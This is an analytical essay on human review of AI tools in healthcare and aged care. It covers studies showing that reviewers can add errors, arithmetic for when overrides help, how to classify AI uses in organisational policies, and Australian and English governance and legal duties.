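Adding a person to a good system does not always improve it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some doctors access to GPT-4 and others only conventional resources. According to *AI Consilium*, access did not significantly improve the doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors did improve with AI, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own, but they still did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

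Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is a problem for oversight policy, because a reviewer who improves a tool's decisions now may make them worse once the tool improves.

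*The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that Microsoft's diagnostic system solved up to 85 per cent of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while the 21 doctors in the comparison solved about 20 per cent. But the doctors were generalists, and The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out that they had to work without search engines, textbooks or colleagues.

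In October 2026 Microsoft AI published a new study, which it describes in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. This time the doctors could use reference materials. On very hard simulated cases the system was right 83 per cent of the time and the doctors 36 per cent. On more typical emergency cases the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

Suppose one of these doctors could override the system, and that her mistakes were independent of the system's. In 1,000 very hard cases, only the system would be right in about 531 and only the doctor in about 61. If she overrode the system every time they disagreed, she would spoil nearly nine right answers for each wrong one she fixed. On the emergency cases, the ratio would be between four and five to one. A sensible doctor would not override every time, but she would need to be very good at recognising which disagreements to press.

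In these simulations, the doctor and the system could ask for the same information. At a bedside, the doctor may also notice that the patient is confused, or learn from a daughter that he stopped taking his tablets. The case for letting someone override a strong system depends mostly on such information, which a home care assessor has and an official reading the file usually lacks.

The general condition is easy to write down. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the tool is wrong, *s* the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and *f* the share of its right answers that they wrongly change. Review reduces the number of errors only if

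*s* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

A tool that is wrong in 10 per cent of 1,000 cases makes 100 errors. If reviewers correct 40 per cent of them, 60 remain. If they also change 3 per cent of the 900 right answers to wrong ones, they add 27 errors, for a total of 87. If they change 5 per cent, they add 45, and the total is 105, which is worse than no review. The table keeps *s* at 40 per cent and varies the tool's accuracy.

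| Errors by the tool in 1,000 cases | Errors after review if *f* is 3% | Errors after review if *f* is 5% | Highest *f* at which review does no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41 | 61 | 0.8% |
| 100 | 87 | 105 | 4.4% |
| 300 | 201 | 215 | 17.1% |

Even fairly careless reviewers reduce the number of errors when a tool is poor, but they double or triple it when the tool is wrong in only 2 per cent of cases, because there are so many correct answers they can change by mistake.

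The calculation assumes that a justified override always produces the right answer, which is often untrue. A doctor may correctly reject a diagnosis of pneumonia and then choose another wrong one. If only half of the justified overrides in the first example led to the right answer, reviewers would fix 20 errors instead of 40, and the total would be 107 errors even with *f* at 3 per cent.

Counting errors also treats them all as equally bad. If missing a cancer is far worse than calling a healthy woman back for another test, a hospital may reasonably accept reviewers who raise several false alarms for each additional cancer they catch. The same reasoning can justify human review of an insurer's refusals even if reviewers approve some unnecessary care.

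Chanda and colleagues published counts that give all three quantities for the dermatology physicians. The chatbot was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 per cent. The physicians gave the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions where it was wrong, and a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 where it was right, so *s* is 34 per cent and *f* is 10 per cent. At those rates, the chatbot would make 125 errors in 1,000 decisions, and the physicians' final answers would contain about 174. The physicians did better with the chatbot than without it, but they would have done better still by accepting all its answers.

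The finding shows that a rise in the clinicians' accuracy is not evidence that they are overseeing the tool well. It does not justify dermatologists accepting everything a chatbot tells them about patients, because the questions came from exam-style collections and contained all the information needed to answer them, which are the best conditions for software.

For the group in the study by Choudhury and colleagues, *s* was 50 per cent and *f* was 16.5 per cent. At those rates, review would reduce errors only if the tool was wrong in more than about a quarter of cases, even if every justified rejection led to the right answer. Both rates might be lower with a more reliable tool, because people who see errors in half of cases have good reason to be suspicious.

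Nobody can yet do this sum for Australia's home care algorithm, because its error rate is unknown. If the rate is high, restoring assessors' power to override would probably help even if they used it clumsily, but if it is low, the benefit would depend largely on how well they chose which results to override. Requiring written reasons for each override might lower *f* by discouraging casual changes, but it could also lower *s* by leading tired assessors to let wrong results stand.

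### What helps reviewers

A reviewer needs enough time to read the case, and the one-second reviews reported at Cigna were too short for that. It is less clear how much extra time helps, and the studies cited here don't establish how many minutes a manager should allow. The doctors in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes for each case and still followed bad advice. In the nurses' study, one group had 45 seconds for each case and the other had no fixed limit, but the two groups saw different cases, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the limit. *AI Consilium* also describes a trial in which doctors using GPT-4 managed patients better but took longer, and some of the improvement may have come from thinking longer.

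**Independent judgment.** Reviewers can record their own answer before they see the software's. Green, who is sceptical of most remedies, considers this one promising because experiments have found that it can improve decisions made with algorithms. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another screening study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result and the AI acted as a third reader. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement did better than conventional reading.

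There is moderately good evidence for having reviewers reach their own judgment before they see the software's answer, but this does not make them immune to its errors. The physicians in the dermatology study all answered first, and they still gave up most of their right answers when the chatbot's wrong answer appeared to have a source. Everett's trial found improvement whether the person or the software answered first, so it gives no strong reason to prefer either order. Independent answers also take nearly as long as doing the work without software, so a busy service may have time for them only in a sample of cases.

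**Training on known errors.** General training in AI seems to do little to help reviewers catch errors. Doctors in Pakistan were still vulnerable to AI errors after a 20-hour course, though without an untrained group we can't tell whether the course helped. Green cites older research in which training reduced automation bias without eliminating it. It seems more useful to show staff the particular mistakes their own tool makes, such as underestimating the needs of people who hide their difficulties. Participants in the nurses' study learned after every case whether the recommendation had been right, and they still accepted half of the wrong ones overall. But the cases were unrelated fictional patients, and the errors had no obvious pattern to learn. Training on known errors is therefore a plausible idea that these studies do not really test.

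The mammogram experiment began with ten correct suggestions to make the AI seem credible. This may matter for designing such training, because a vendor's demonstration that includes only successes could have the same effect on new staff.

**Displayed uncertainty.** A randomised trial directly supports showing a warning on doubtful results. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training judged six written cases with advice from ChatGPT, which was wrong in three. Half also learned how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, and saw an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

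The trial tested the two kinds of information together, so either might be responsible. The traffic light averaged ratings from three other AI models, which may be good at spotting errors planted by a researcher but much worse at spotting errors they would have made themselves. A false green light could be more dangerous than no light, for the same reason that a plausible citation is. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that accurate warnings help, but such warnings are hard to produce in ordinary use.

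The best argument for directing review at doubtful cases comes from the arithmetic of overrides. In the earlier example, the tool makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and reviewers correct 40 per cent of the errors but wrongly change 5 per cent of the right answers. If they check every case, errors rise to 105. If the service can pick out 200 cases that contain 70 of the errors, and reviewers check only those, they will correct 28 errors and wrongly change six or seven right answers, leaving about 79 errors in all. With the same total review time, they will also have five times as long for each case.

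The Swedish trial is encouraging because it concentrated the second radiologist's time on a small group of mammograms. However, these were the mammograms most likely to show cancer, which are not necessarily the ones the software is most likely to get wrong. A home care service would have to find its own signs of a doubtful result, such as contradictory answers, a level that has dropped since the last assessment, or an assessor who disagrees. In the example, nobody would see the 30 errors outside the 200 selected cases, so the service would also need to check a random sample of the rest.

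## How an organisation's policy sorts approved and prohibited uses

Even trained and careful reviewers miss errors, so a care organisation has to decide in advance how closely someone must check each use of software and which uses to prohibit. It sets this out in an AI policy.

Most policies sort uses into three classes, though the names vary. Staff can go ahead with an approved use on their own. NSW Health (2024) gives the example of a manager asking a public chatbot for ideas for a team event. A conditional use requires specified safeguards, such as a clinician's review or the patient's consent. A prohibited use is not allowed even if someone promises to check the result carefully.

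A policy also needs a rule for uses that nobody has considered yet. WA Health's *Artificial Intelligence Standard* (2025), which applies to public health services in Western Australia, tells staff to use only systems that have passed an assessment and received approval, so a new use is prohibited until someone approves it. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for veterans, is more permissive. According to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), VA health staff may develop or acquire AI without formal approval from either of the two national teams that coordinate it.

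### The parts of a policy

A policy starts by defining its scope. WA Health's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2025) covers free software, trials, and work that staff do on their own phones. *Approval & Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (Mayne, 2025) extends the rules of an NHS trust in Somerset, England, to software in which AI is only a secondary function. A records system that gains an AI "summarise" button in an update would fall under that policy, even though nobody bought it as an AI product.

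A policy with a broad scope can still leave out some automated decisions if it defines AI narrowly. In its public statement of July 2026, the Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission, Australia's aged care regulator, excludes rules-based automation from its definition of AI. A 2025 memorandum from OMB, the White House budget office, is binding on VA and other federal agencies and also excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. A care provider that copied either definition would have no AI rule for a points formula that ranks its waiting list. WA Health avoids this gap by asking health services to apply its standard to other automated decision-making systems that carry an elevated risk.

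The register records what the organisation uses. In Somerset, staff must enter every AI product, including web-based ones, on the trust's register of information assets. Before using a product, they also need a data protection assessment and approval from three teams, but they can consult a list of software already approved. The Australian regulator's register includes proposed and exploratory uses as well as approved ones, so managers can also see what staff want and do not yet have. VA's inventory had 367 uses in January 2026, according to U.S. Medicine. Its health service had 253 of them, and VA considered 68 per cent of those high-impact.

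WA Health uses a checklist of risk questions to determine how much scrutiny a clinical AI proposal gets, including which committee considers it and what evidence the applicant must supply. The questions cover whether the medical device regulator has approved the product or does not regulate it, whether the product is for research or routine care, and whether it will use personal information. They also cover effects on Aboriginal people, people from other cultural and language backgrounds, and people in poorer circumstances.

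The strictest rules usually concern personal data. WA Health staff may not put personal or health information into a public generative AI tool unless they have specific approval to release that information for public use, which they are unlikely to get for a patient's notes. An NHS trust in east London prohibits staff from using any generative AI with patient, staff or commercial data unless its Digital Solutions Board has approved it (ELFT, 2026).

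Training requirements vary more in quality. The aged care regulator expects staff to complete a course on the foundations of safe AI use before they use approved tools. OMB requires training specific to the system and how staff use it, at least for high-impact uses. The trials of doctors trained in AI suggest that OMB's rule is better, because a general course still left the doctors vulnerable to a chatbot's errors.

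OMB also has a good model for exceptions, which makes it hard for them to become normal practice without anyone noticing. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a safeguard if following it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must give reasons in writing, renew the waiver every year and report it to OMB, and the agency must normally publish a summary. Small, short pilots are exempt from the safeguards, but the officer must certify them, and people should be able to opt out where possible.

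The section on breaches should set out what happens when someone breaks the rules. Health services in Western Australia must report breaches in an annual audit. Somerset's policy is mainly about who is to blame. In one of its examples, an employee accepts a diagnostic tool's result without review and misses a diagnosis, and Mayne concludes that "the liability is with the user". A policy's statement about liability does not settle the legal question, and English courts generally hold employers responsible for their staff's negligence at work. The example may also discourage a tired doctor from reporting that she trusted a wrong result.

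Review dates vary widely, and they are of little use if the reviewer does not check the policy against current law. NHS Coventry and Warwickshire Integrated Care Board's *Artificial Intelligence Usage Policy* (2025) was due for review after eight months. North East and North Cumbria Integrated Care Board's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) and approval Policy* (2026), from another body that plans and pays for NHS care, is not due for review until June 2028. Its managers reviewed the first version in June 2026 and recorded that it needed no changes, although it still included an instruction for staff to follow Article 22 of the UK GDPR, which Articles 22A to 22D had replaced four months earlier.

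### Why approval covers a tool and a purpose together

The simplest policy is a list of approved tools. NZDSN (2025), a network of disability service providers in New Zealand, offers its members a template that defines an approved tool as one the organisation has assessed and authorised. Staff can follow such a list easily, but it doesn't distinguish between different uses of the same tool, such as using a general chatbot to draft a staff newsletter and using it to summarise a patient's history.

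The US Office of Management and Budget considers an AI use high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on matters such as health, safety or access to services. In health care, it presumes that uses in diagnosis, risk assessment, treatment and the allocation of care under public insurance are high-impact. An official who disagrees with that presumption must explain why in writing. A use can be high-impact even if a human oversees it, so an agency cannot avoid the rules just by adding a reviewer.

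High-impact uses require seven safeguards: testing before use, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring, training for operators, human oversight, a route of appeal, and a way for users and the public to comment. VA applied these to Ambient AI Scribe, a trial tool that listens to appointments and drafts the notes. It did not apply them to VA GPT or Microsoft's Copilot Chat, two general chatbots that staff may use with patient information. VA leaders compared the chatbots to search engines and stressed that users were responsible for how they used them.

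Inspectors then looked at 135 prompts that staff had shared for use with the chatbots. They classed 79 as clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes and 17 for summarising. Staff were therefore using the chatbots for much the same work as the scribe, without the same safeguards. This shows that approving a general tool for office work does not stop staff from using it for clinical work. The sample cannot establish what proportion of all chatbot use was clinical, because it came from people keen enough to share their prompts.

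The search engine comparison fails because a chatbot writes new text that can go straight into a record. The inspectors cite a study of AI-written clinical notes in which 1.5 per cent of the output was false and 44 per cent of those errors were major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The AI also left out 3.5 per cent of relevant sentences, and 17 per cent of these omissions were major. At those rates, the AI would make about seven major false statements per 1,000 sentences it wrote and about six major omissions per 1,000 relevant sentences in the source.

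The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and documents for their review. They used prompts that colleagues had evaluated and checked the output against the originals. They reasoned that this use was not high-impact because AI was not the principal basis for their findings, which seems right. Using the same product was reasonable for their office research but risky in a clinic, where nobody had evaluated the prompts.

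Approving a purpose without naming the tool would also be inadequate. "AI may draft clinic notes" would allow both a product that stores recordings securely and one that sells them. NSW Health requires anyone approving AI to document how both the system and its proposed use meet state and national requirements.

An approval should also lapse when the tool changes substantially. When the inspectors began, Copilot Chat at VA could not search the web, but VA later reported that it could. Its answers might be more current, but they may also draw on unreliable websites, so tests of the old version are a less reliable guide to the new one. WA Health's contracts must require suppliers to announce new AI features and let the customer opt out of them. A hospital can then decide whether a new feature needs its own approval.

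### What published policies allow

Industry groups and charities publish policy templates for aged care providers. LeadingAge Illinois, an American providers' association, publishes the *Artificial Intelligence Policy Template* (2025). COTA Queensland's *Toolkit guidelines and newsletter available to support embedding artificial intelligence* describes an Australian template for administration, client communication and report writing, which providers should use alongside a fuller AI policy. The table compares the American template with the rules of three public bodies.

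| Organisation | Allows | Bars | Human check or consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| WA Health | Clinical AI designed for the task, with approval from a clinical governance body | Patient details in public chatbots; AI that decides about patients by itself | A qualified clinician makes the final decision; patients normally consent and can opt out |
| North East and North Cumbria Integrated Care Board | Public chatbots for non-clinical work | Personal or business-sensitive data in public chatbots | Staff verify the output; a human reviews any diagnosis or treatment |
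| VA | Two general chatbots for work with patient information | Veterans' data in unapproved services | Users check the output; high-impact uses have further safeguards |
| LeadingAge Illinois | AI in personal care and monitoring | Sharing health information outside the provider's confidentiality rules | Informed consent before use |

All four protect personal information, but they differ on clinical work. WA Health requires clinical systems to be trained on suitable clinical data that represents the state's population, and tells health services to avoid tools whose makers have not disclosed how they were trained. Few general chatbots could meet those conditions. A nurse in Perth would therefore probably break the rules by using one to summarise a patient's history, while a nurse at VA could use a chatbot provided by her employer for the same task.

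Bans on a whole technology may not last. In February 2024 Monash Health, a large Victorian health service, adopted state guidance that ruled out generative AI for clinical care, and explained it to staff in *New State Guidelines* (2024). WA Health now lists AI-assisted clinical scribes among its own uses, under "workplace productivity". Its standard requires a clinician to review and confirm the notes, even though that label makes a scribe sound like an office tool.

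The *Artificial intelligence (AI) transparency statement* from Australia's Office of the Inspector-General of Aged Care says that the office does not use AI to make decisions, exercise powers or determine outcomes. It also rules out automated decision-making and recommendation systems, which appears to include systems that follow fixed rules as well as those that use AI. Staff use AI for tasks such as transcribing voicemails, and they keep the recordings and check the transcripts.

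The Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission lets staff ask its AI tools to compare options, identify risks and recommend a course of action. The tools may not make decisions or take administrative action without human intervention, but that wording does not rule out staff approving a recommendation without checking it.

The disability regulator's approach is in between. The NDIS Commission's *Artificial intelligence (AI) transparency statement* (2026) describes a plan to have language models label complaints and incident reports, for example to mark that someone was physically injured. The models would not recommend regulatory action or decide anything. But officers could search for records by label, so a complaint with a missing label might never reach the officer who should read it. OMB warns that AI can create a risk by silently failing to act.

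### Bans that come from law and bans that come from choice

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI that exploits someone's vulnerability due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system's aim or effect is to materially distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. An app that took advantage of a resident's memory loss to sell her the same expensive subscription every week could meet these conditions, but a reminder to drink water would not. Because the effect is enough, a care home could not defend the app by showing that its maker meant well.

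Illinois passed a narrower but more detailed law in August 2025, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and they may not let AI make therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect clients' emotions. They may use AI for scheduling, billing and help with notes, but if the note-taking involves recording or transcribing a session, they must first explain the purpose in writing and obtain consent. A therapist must review and approve any treatment plan that AI drafts.

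The Illinois law therefore has its own approved, conditional and prohibited uses. A care home in Illinois could not offer residents a therapy chatbot, even if they liked it and a nurse read every transcript. The law probably doesn't cover a chatbot that only discusses football, but it is less clear whether it would apply if a grieving resident started confiding in the chatbot.

Many other bans are an organisation's own choice. Mersey Care NHS Foundation Trust's *Embracing AI Responsibly* approves only Microsoft's Copilot tools. It says that what staff enter into these tools stays secure within the NHS network, but still tells them not to enter data from care records. It also bars ChatGPT and the transcription service Otter AI from all work, including work that involves no personal information. The trust could relax these cautious rules without new legislation.

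State law obliges health services to comply with WA Health's mandatory policies, so hospitals must follow its requirement that a clinician make the final decision. But the department wrote that requirement and can amend it. The Australian regulators' promises about their own decisions are even easier to change, since a new statement could replace them next year.

The difference between bans required by law and bans the organisation chose matters most when someone asks for an exception. Mersey Care could let one team use Copilot with care records for a trial, but an Illinois care home's manager has no power to approve a therapy chatbot. Staff would benefit if the organisation cited the law behind each ban in its policy, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman suggests for automated rules, or noted that the ban was its own choice.

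### Four uses and one decision procedure

The following procedure combines the main questions in these policies. It starts with the questions that can rule out a use, so that nobody spends time designing a human check for a use that is prohibited.

1. Write down the tool, the task, the information it will receive and the people it could affect.
2. If a law forbids the use, prohibit it.
3. If the tool may not receive the information, prohibit the use with that tool.
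4. Ask what would happen if the output were wrong and nobody noticed. If the answer is nothing serious, approve the use.
5. Otherwise, name a person who could catch the error in time, and say what that person will look at besides the output. Allow the use on those conditions, or prohibit it if there is no such person.

| Use | Result | Required human check |
|---|---|---|
| AI scribe in a clinic | Conditional | The clinician corrects and confirms the note before anyone relies on it |
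| Fall-detection camera in a resident's room | Conditional | A care worker goes to the resident after each alert, and normal rounds continue |
| Care plan drafted in a public chatbot | Prohibited | No check would be enough |
| Automated change of medication dose | Prohibited, with a possible exception for approved devices | A prescriber approves each change, or sets limits for the device in advance |

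The scribe passes the first three steps if the clinic has a secure product and the patient agrees to the recording. In some countries it may count as a medical device, depending on what it does. It fails the fourth step because a wrong allergy or dose in the notes could hurt the patient months later. The clinician can catch such an error because she was in the room.

She will probably find false statements more easily than omissions, since omissions leave nothing on the screen to question. Before opening the draft, she could jot down the two or three most important points, then check that the draft includes them. This takes less than a minute. A patient who refuses the scribe should get the same appointment, with handwritten or typed notes.

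Step three is the difficult one for the fall-detection camera. LeadingAge Illinois' template would require the provider to inform the resident or her legal representative and obtain informed consent. Somerset's policy forbids using AI to track anyone's physical location without that person's informed consent, and lets people opt out of surveillance without penalty. A fixed camera that only detects falls may not count as tracking. If it does, a literal reading of Somerset's rule would prevent its use for residents with advanced dementia, who are among the people most likely to fall. A care home's policy should therefore state who can decide for a resident who cannot consent, and how staff will respond if she seems distressed by the camera.

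The camera has to raise the alarm without waiting for approval, so the human is on the loop. OMB accepts that requiring human approval can be impractical when a safety mechanism must act at once. A care worker who visits after each alert will catch the false alarms, but only someone who checks without an alert will catch a fall that the camera missed, so the home should not cut its rounds when it installs the system. If a manager later wants to use the footage to time care workers' visits, that new purpose needs a new decision.

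The care plan fails at step three, when the nurse pastes in the resident's details. This discloses them before she checks the draft, and her check cannot reverse the disclosure. Removing the name may not help much if the text still describes a 94-year-old former pilot with Parkinson's disease in a small town. NSW Health would not allow the use even with no identifying details, because its 2024 guidance bars the use of unregulated generative AI such as ChatGPT for any clinical purpose.

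The same task could become conditional if done with a secure tool that the provider has approved for drafting care plans. A nurse who knows the resident would compare each item with the assessment and go through the plan with the resident or family. She should look especially for generic advice, such as "encourage daily walks" for someone who cannot stand.

Software that changes a dose by itself fails at step five if nobody sees the change before the patient takes the medicine. WA Health would prohibit it, because a clinician must make the final decision about treatment. The use is conditional if the software only recommends a dose and a prescriber decides after checking the patient's kidney function, weight and other medicines. The prescriber needs to see those facts on the same screen.

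Automated insulin pumps make an absolute ban hard to defend. They adjust the dose every few minutes in response to blood glucose, and no doctor could approve each change. A sensible exception would cover devices that the regulator has approved for that purpose and that work within limits a prescriber sets for each patient. WA Health's wording does not clearly allow such devices, unless setting the limits counts as making the final decision. OMB would treat the pump as high-impact and require the seven safeguards, including, where practicable, a fail-safe to minimise the risk of serious harm.

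### Staff who use unapproved tools

Some staff use public chatbots regardless of their organisation's policy. HelloCare (2026) reports that Australian aged care workers have used tools such as ChatGPT to complete progress notes and other clinical documents. It says the health department reportedly scrutinised several providers in the previous year after staff entered sensitive details about residents, in breach of the Privacy Act. This trade news report gives no count of the breaches, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

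NHS Providers, which represents NHS trusts in England, found that communications staff widely used tools such as ChatGPT informally, often without formal approval. It found no evidence that they used these tools to produce clinical or other patient information without proper checks by professionals. Press officers handle fewer patient records than nurses do, so the finding may not apply to a ward or a care home. Ward staff also have more notes to write and risk more by admitting to unapproved use, so an anonymous survey would show their habits better than disciplinary records would.

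Critics of strict bans argue that staff keep using prohibited tools and hide it. A ban does not help staff finish their notes by the end of a shift. A care worker who has pasted a resident's history into ChatGPT on her own phone is unlikely to report it if she expects to lose her job. Her employer then cannot warn the family, correct the record or learn which task she needed help with. Blocking the website on work computers would not stop her from using her phone and may encourage it.

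The argument is plausible, but these reports do not test it. HelloCare attributes the use of chatbots to staff shortages and the ageing population, not to bans. Some people also ask before using AI. Pulse Today's *GPs warned against using artificial intelligence without ICB approval* reports that an NHS information governance team in north-west England and the Midlands had heard from numerous GP practices that wanted to introduce AI. The team told them to complete a data protection assessment and obtain approval first.

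A ban can also do some good even if it makes the remaining use harder to detect. For example, a ban that cut the number of staff pasting notes into a public chatbot from forty to ten would prevent most of the disclosures. Permitting chatbots also does not guarantee that an organisation can see how staff use them. VA gave its staff chatbots and encouraged them to share prompts, but it still could not measure how much they used the chatbots for clinical work or identify which records AI had helped to write.

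The risk that staff will hide their use of public AI tools is a much better reason to provide an approved tool for the same task than to let them put residents' details into public ones, which may be illegal. If an organisation bans ChatGPT for progress notes and offers no alternative, staff still have the same workload. They have fewer reasons to hide what they do if the organisation provides a secure AI scribe, answers requests for new uses within a couple of weeks and does not punish people who promptly report a first mistake. The organisation could test whether this works by comparing visits to public chatbots on its network before and after it introduces the approved tool, and by using an anonymous survey to pick up use on personal phones.

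## Fitting AI policy into clinical governance

If a policy requires a nurse to check every software alert, someone has to train her, cover for her when she is ill and find out whether she can keep up. Hospitals and care homes already have managers and committees who do this for medicines and equipment. It usually makes sense to give them the new duties, because a separate AI committee would have no authority over rosters or drug charts.

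Suppose an Australian care home wants software that reads residents' vital signs and care notes and alerts staff when someone may be getting seriously ill. Hospitals have similar tools. Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence In Healthcare* describes one in Queensland that scores patients' vital signs and predicts deterioration up to eight hours ahead. The table matches each clause of an AI policy to a process the home should already have. The numbers refer to outcomes in the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Strengthened Aged Care Quality Standards* (2025).

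| Policy clause | Existing process | Outcome | What to add for the alert software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves a tool and its purpose | Approval of new procedures | 5.1 | Evidence from frail older people, and a named role that answers alerts |
| How the tool can fail | Clinical risk register | 2.4 | An entry for each kind of failure, with an owner |
| Who may reject a result | Credentialing and scope of practice | 2.9, 5.1 | A practical test on this tool, for agency nurses too |
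| What residents learn and agree to | Consent | 1.3, 2.7 | A way to leave out someone who refuses |
| Software that affects medicines | Medication safety | 5.3 | A prescriber's decision before any change |
| How people object | Complaints | 2.6 | A question about whether software played a part |
| What directors see | Reporting to the board | 2.3, 5.1 | Unanswered alerts as well as false ones |

The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Clinical Use Guide* (2025) treats a new AI tool much like a new treatment, referring clinicians to the Commission's existing advice on introducing new procedures. An aged care home's approval committee should ask whether the maker tested the software on people like the home's residents. A model built on data from younger hospital patients might flag a 92-year-old's usual low blood pressure as an emergency every night.

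Each entry in the risk register needs to describe a situation specific enough to act on, rather than a general concern such as "The AI may be inaccurate". For example, if the entry is "An alert sounds while the only nurse is with a dying resident", the manager knows to arrange for a second person to receive the alert.

Credentialing is how a health service checks a clinician's qualifications and decides what work she may do there. A nurse's registration shows that she can assess a resident, but not that she knows what a particular AI tool does when a sensor comes loose. The Association of periOperative Registered Nurses (2026), which represents American operating-theatre nurses, recommends verifying that staff are competent with the AI tools they use.

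The aged care standards partly settle who gives consent when a resident has dementia. A provider should turn to a substitute decision-maker only after trying every way of supporting the resident to decide for herself, so the home should not simply collect signatures from families. The standards also protect staff who complain about care, so a nurse can safely report that the alerts are useless.

### The provider's duty and its directors'

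The outcomes in the aged care standards have been legally binding since 1 November 2025. The "actions" listed under each outcome describe ways to achieve it. The standards on governance and clinical care have no clause specifically about AI, but their general wording covers it. The governing body must oversee all of the provider's operations, and the provider must make clinical governance part of its corporate governance. A board that treated the alert software purely as an IT purchase could fall short of both requirements.

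Section 179 of the Aged Care Act adds a duty with heavier penalties. A provider must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its conduct does not harm people's health and safety while it is delivering their care (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025). What is reasonably practicable depends on the likelihood and severity of the harm, what the provider knows or ought to know about preventing it, the available means of prevention, and the person's rights, including the right to take risks. If the software's log shows that nobody answers alerts after midnight, the provider ought to know this even if no manager has opened the log.

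The civil penalties apply to serious failures, meaning conduct that exposes someone to a risk of death or serious injury or illness and that involves a significant failure or is part of a systematic pattern. One missed alert might not qualify, but a roster that left alerts unanswered every night could. If a serious failure results in death, serious injury or illness, a company faces up to 4,800 penalty units, which the law firm Maddocks puts at A$1,584,000. A court can also order the company to compensate a person who survives with a serious injury or illness.

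Section 180 requires a provider's "responsible persons", broadly its directors and senior executives, to exercise due diligence to ensure the provider meets this duty. They must take reasonable steps to understand how the provider's services could harm people, give it suitable resources, and make sure it responds promptly to information about risks. They can be personally liable even if no court has found the provider liable. A director of the care home should know roughly how many alerts the model produces, who answers them and what happens when nobody does, but she need not understand the model's mathematics.

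A contract that makes the software company pay for missed alerts may help an aged care provider recover money, but the provider cannot transfer its responsibility for residents' safety. The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Guide to Aged Care Law* gives the example of a home that knew a resident was likely to fall but did not clear its walkways or install handrails. Buying a fall-detection camera would not have excused that home, because the camera detects a fall only after it has happened.

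### What professional bodies expect of clinicians

Australian hospitals work under separate rules, the National Safety and Quality Health Service Standards, which include standards on clinical governance and medication safety. The main document on AI for individual clinicians is the commission's August 2025 guide, which makes them accountable for every AI output that informs a clinical decision, finding or record. They should review each alert, record what they did about it, and investigate further if an output contradicts their clinical intuition.

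In *Pragmatic AI guidance for clinicians*, the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care lists its companion documents, which work through scenarios about AI scribes and medical images. A nurse who deals with alerts has only the general advice.

Ahpra, which works with the professions' national boards to regulate health practitioners, takes a similar position. Its *Meeting your professional obligations when using Artificial Intelligence in healthcare* tells practitioners that they remain responsible for safe care whatever technology they use, even if the medical device regulator has approved the tool. The Nursing and Midwifery Board of Australia's *Applying your code of conduct to evolving technologies* (2024) directs nurses to the same principles. Ahpra also wants the "user/organisation" to test a tool before clinical use, which leaves unclear who must do the testing, although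 realistically only the organisation can.

### Clinical safety officers in England

The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects health and social care in England, published its first formal statement on AI in May 2026, according to Mills & Reeve's *Regulator sets out its approach to artificial intelligence* (2026). CQC's *Artificial intelligence in health and social care* (2026) applies its existing regulations to AI, so the rule on safe care covers AI as equipment and the rule on good governance covers monitoring its outputs. CQC does not approve particular products. It expects AI to support human decisions without replacing them. It also acknowledges that accountability can be unclear when things go wrong, and that human oversight can increase workload.

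CQC says that whether a provider has AI does not predict its rating. But Pulse reports that CQC's draft framework for GP practices mentions AI as an example of the innovation expected for an "outstanding" rating. A practice manager could reasonably take that as encouragement to buy AI.

The technical standard DCB0160 gives more practical instructions to organisations that use health IT, including social care providers. Each must appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a senior clinician with current professional registration, according to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*. The officer manages a hazard log of what could go wrong and how it could harm patients, as the consultancy 8fold Governance explains in *What is DCB0160*. The officer's team then summarises the system's safety in a report for top management to approve, and keeps both documents up to date.

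One hazard of the alert software might be that an alert arrives while the nurse is busy and a resident's sepsis goes untreated. The log would record how likely and how serious this is, the control (for example, sending the alert to a second person after five minutes), and evidence from a night shift that the control works.

A companion standard, DCB0129, requires the manufacturer to assess its own product. The AI and Digital Regulations Service, run by English health regulators and advisory bodies, tells NHS organisations that they may ask for the manufacturer's safety report, including any risk controls it has transferred to the user. These transferred controls deserve the closest reading because they can create work for the buyer's staff. For example, a manufacturer may deal with false alerts by instructing a nurse to check every alert, and the buyer then has to make time for the nurse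 to do this.

NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that organisations need only "have regard to" the current versions of these standards, although official guidance for adopters, the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, calls them legally required. Parliament has since strengthened the duty to "must comply", which NHS England will probably use for revised versions. NHS England consulted on revisions until 11 September 2026, after focus groups told it that the standards lacked rules on AI governance and were too weakly enforced.

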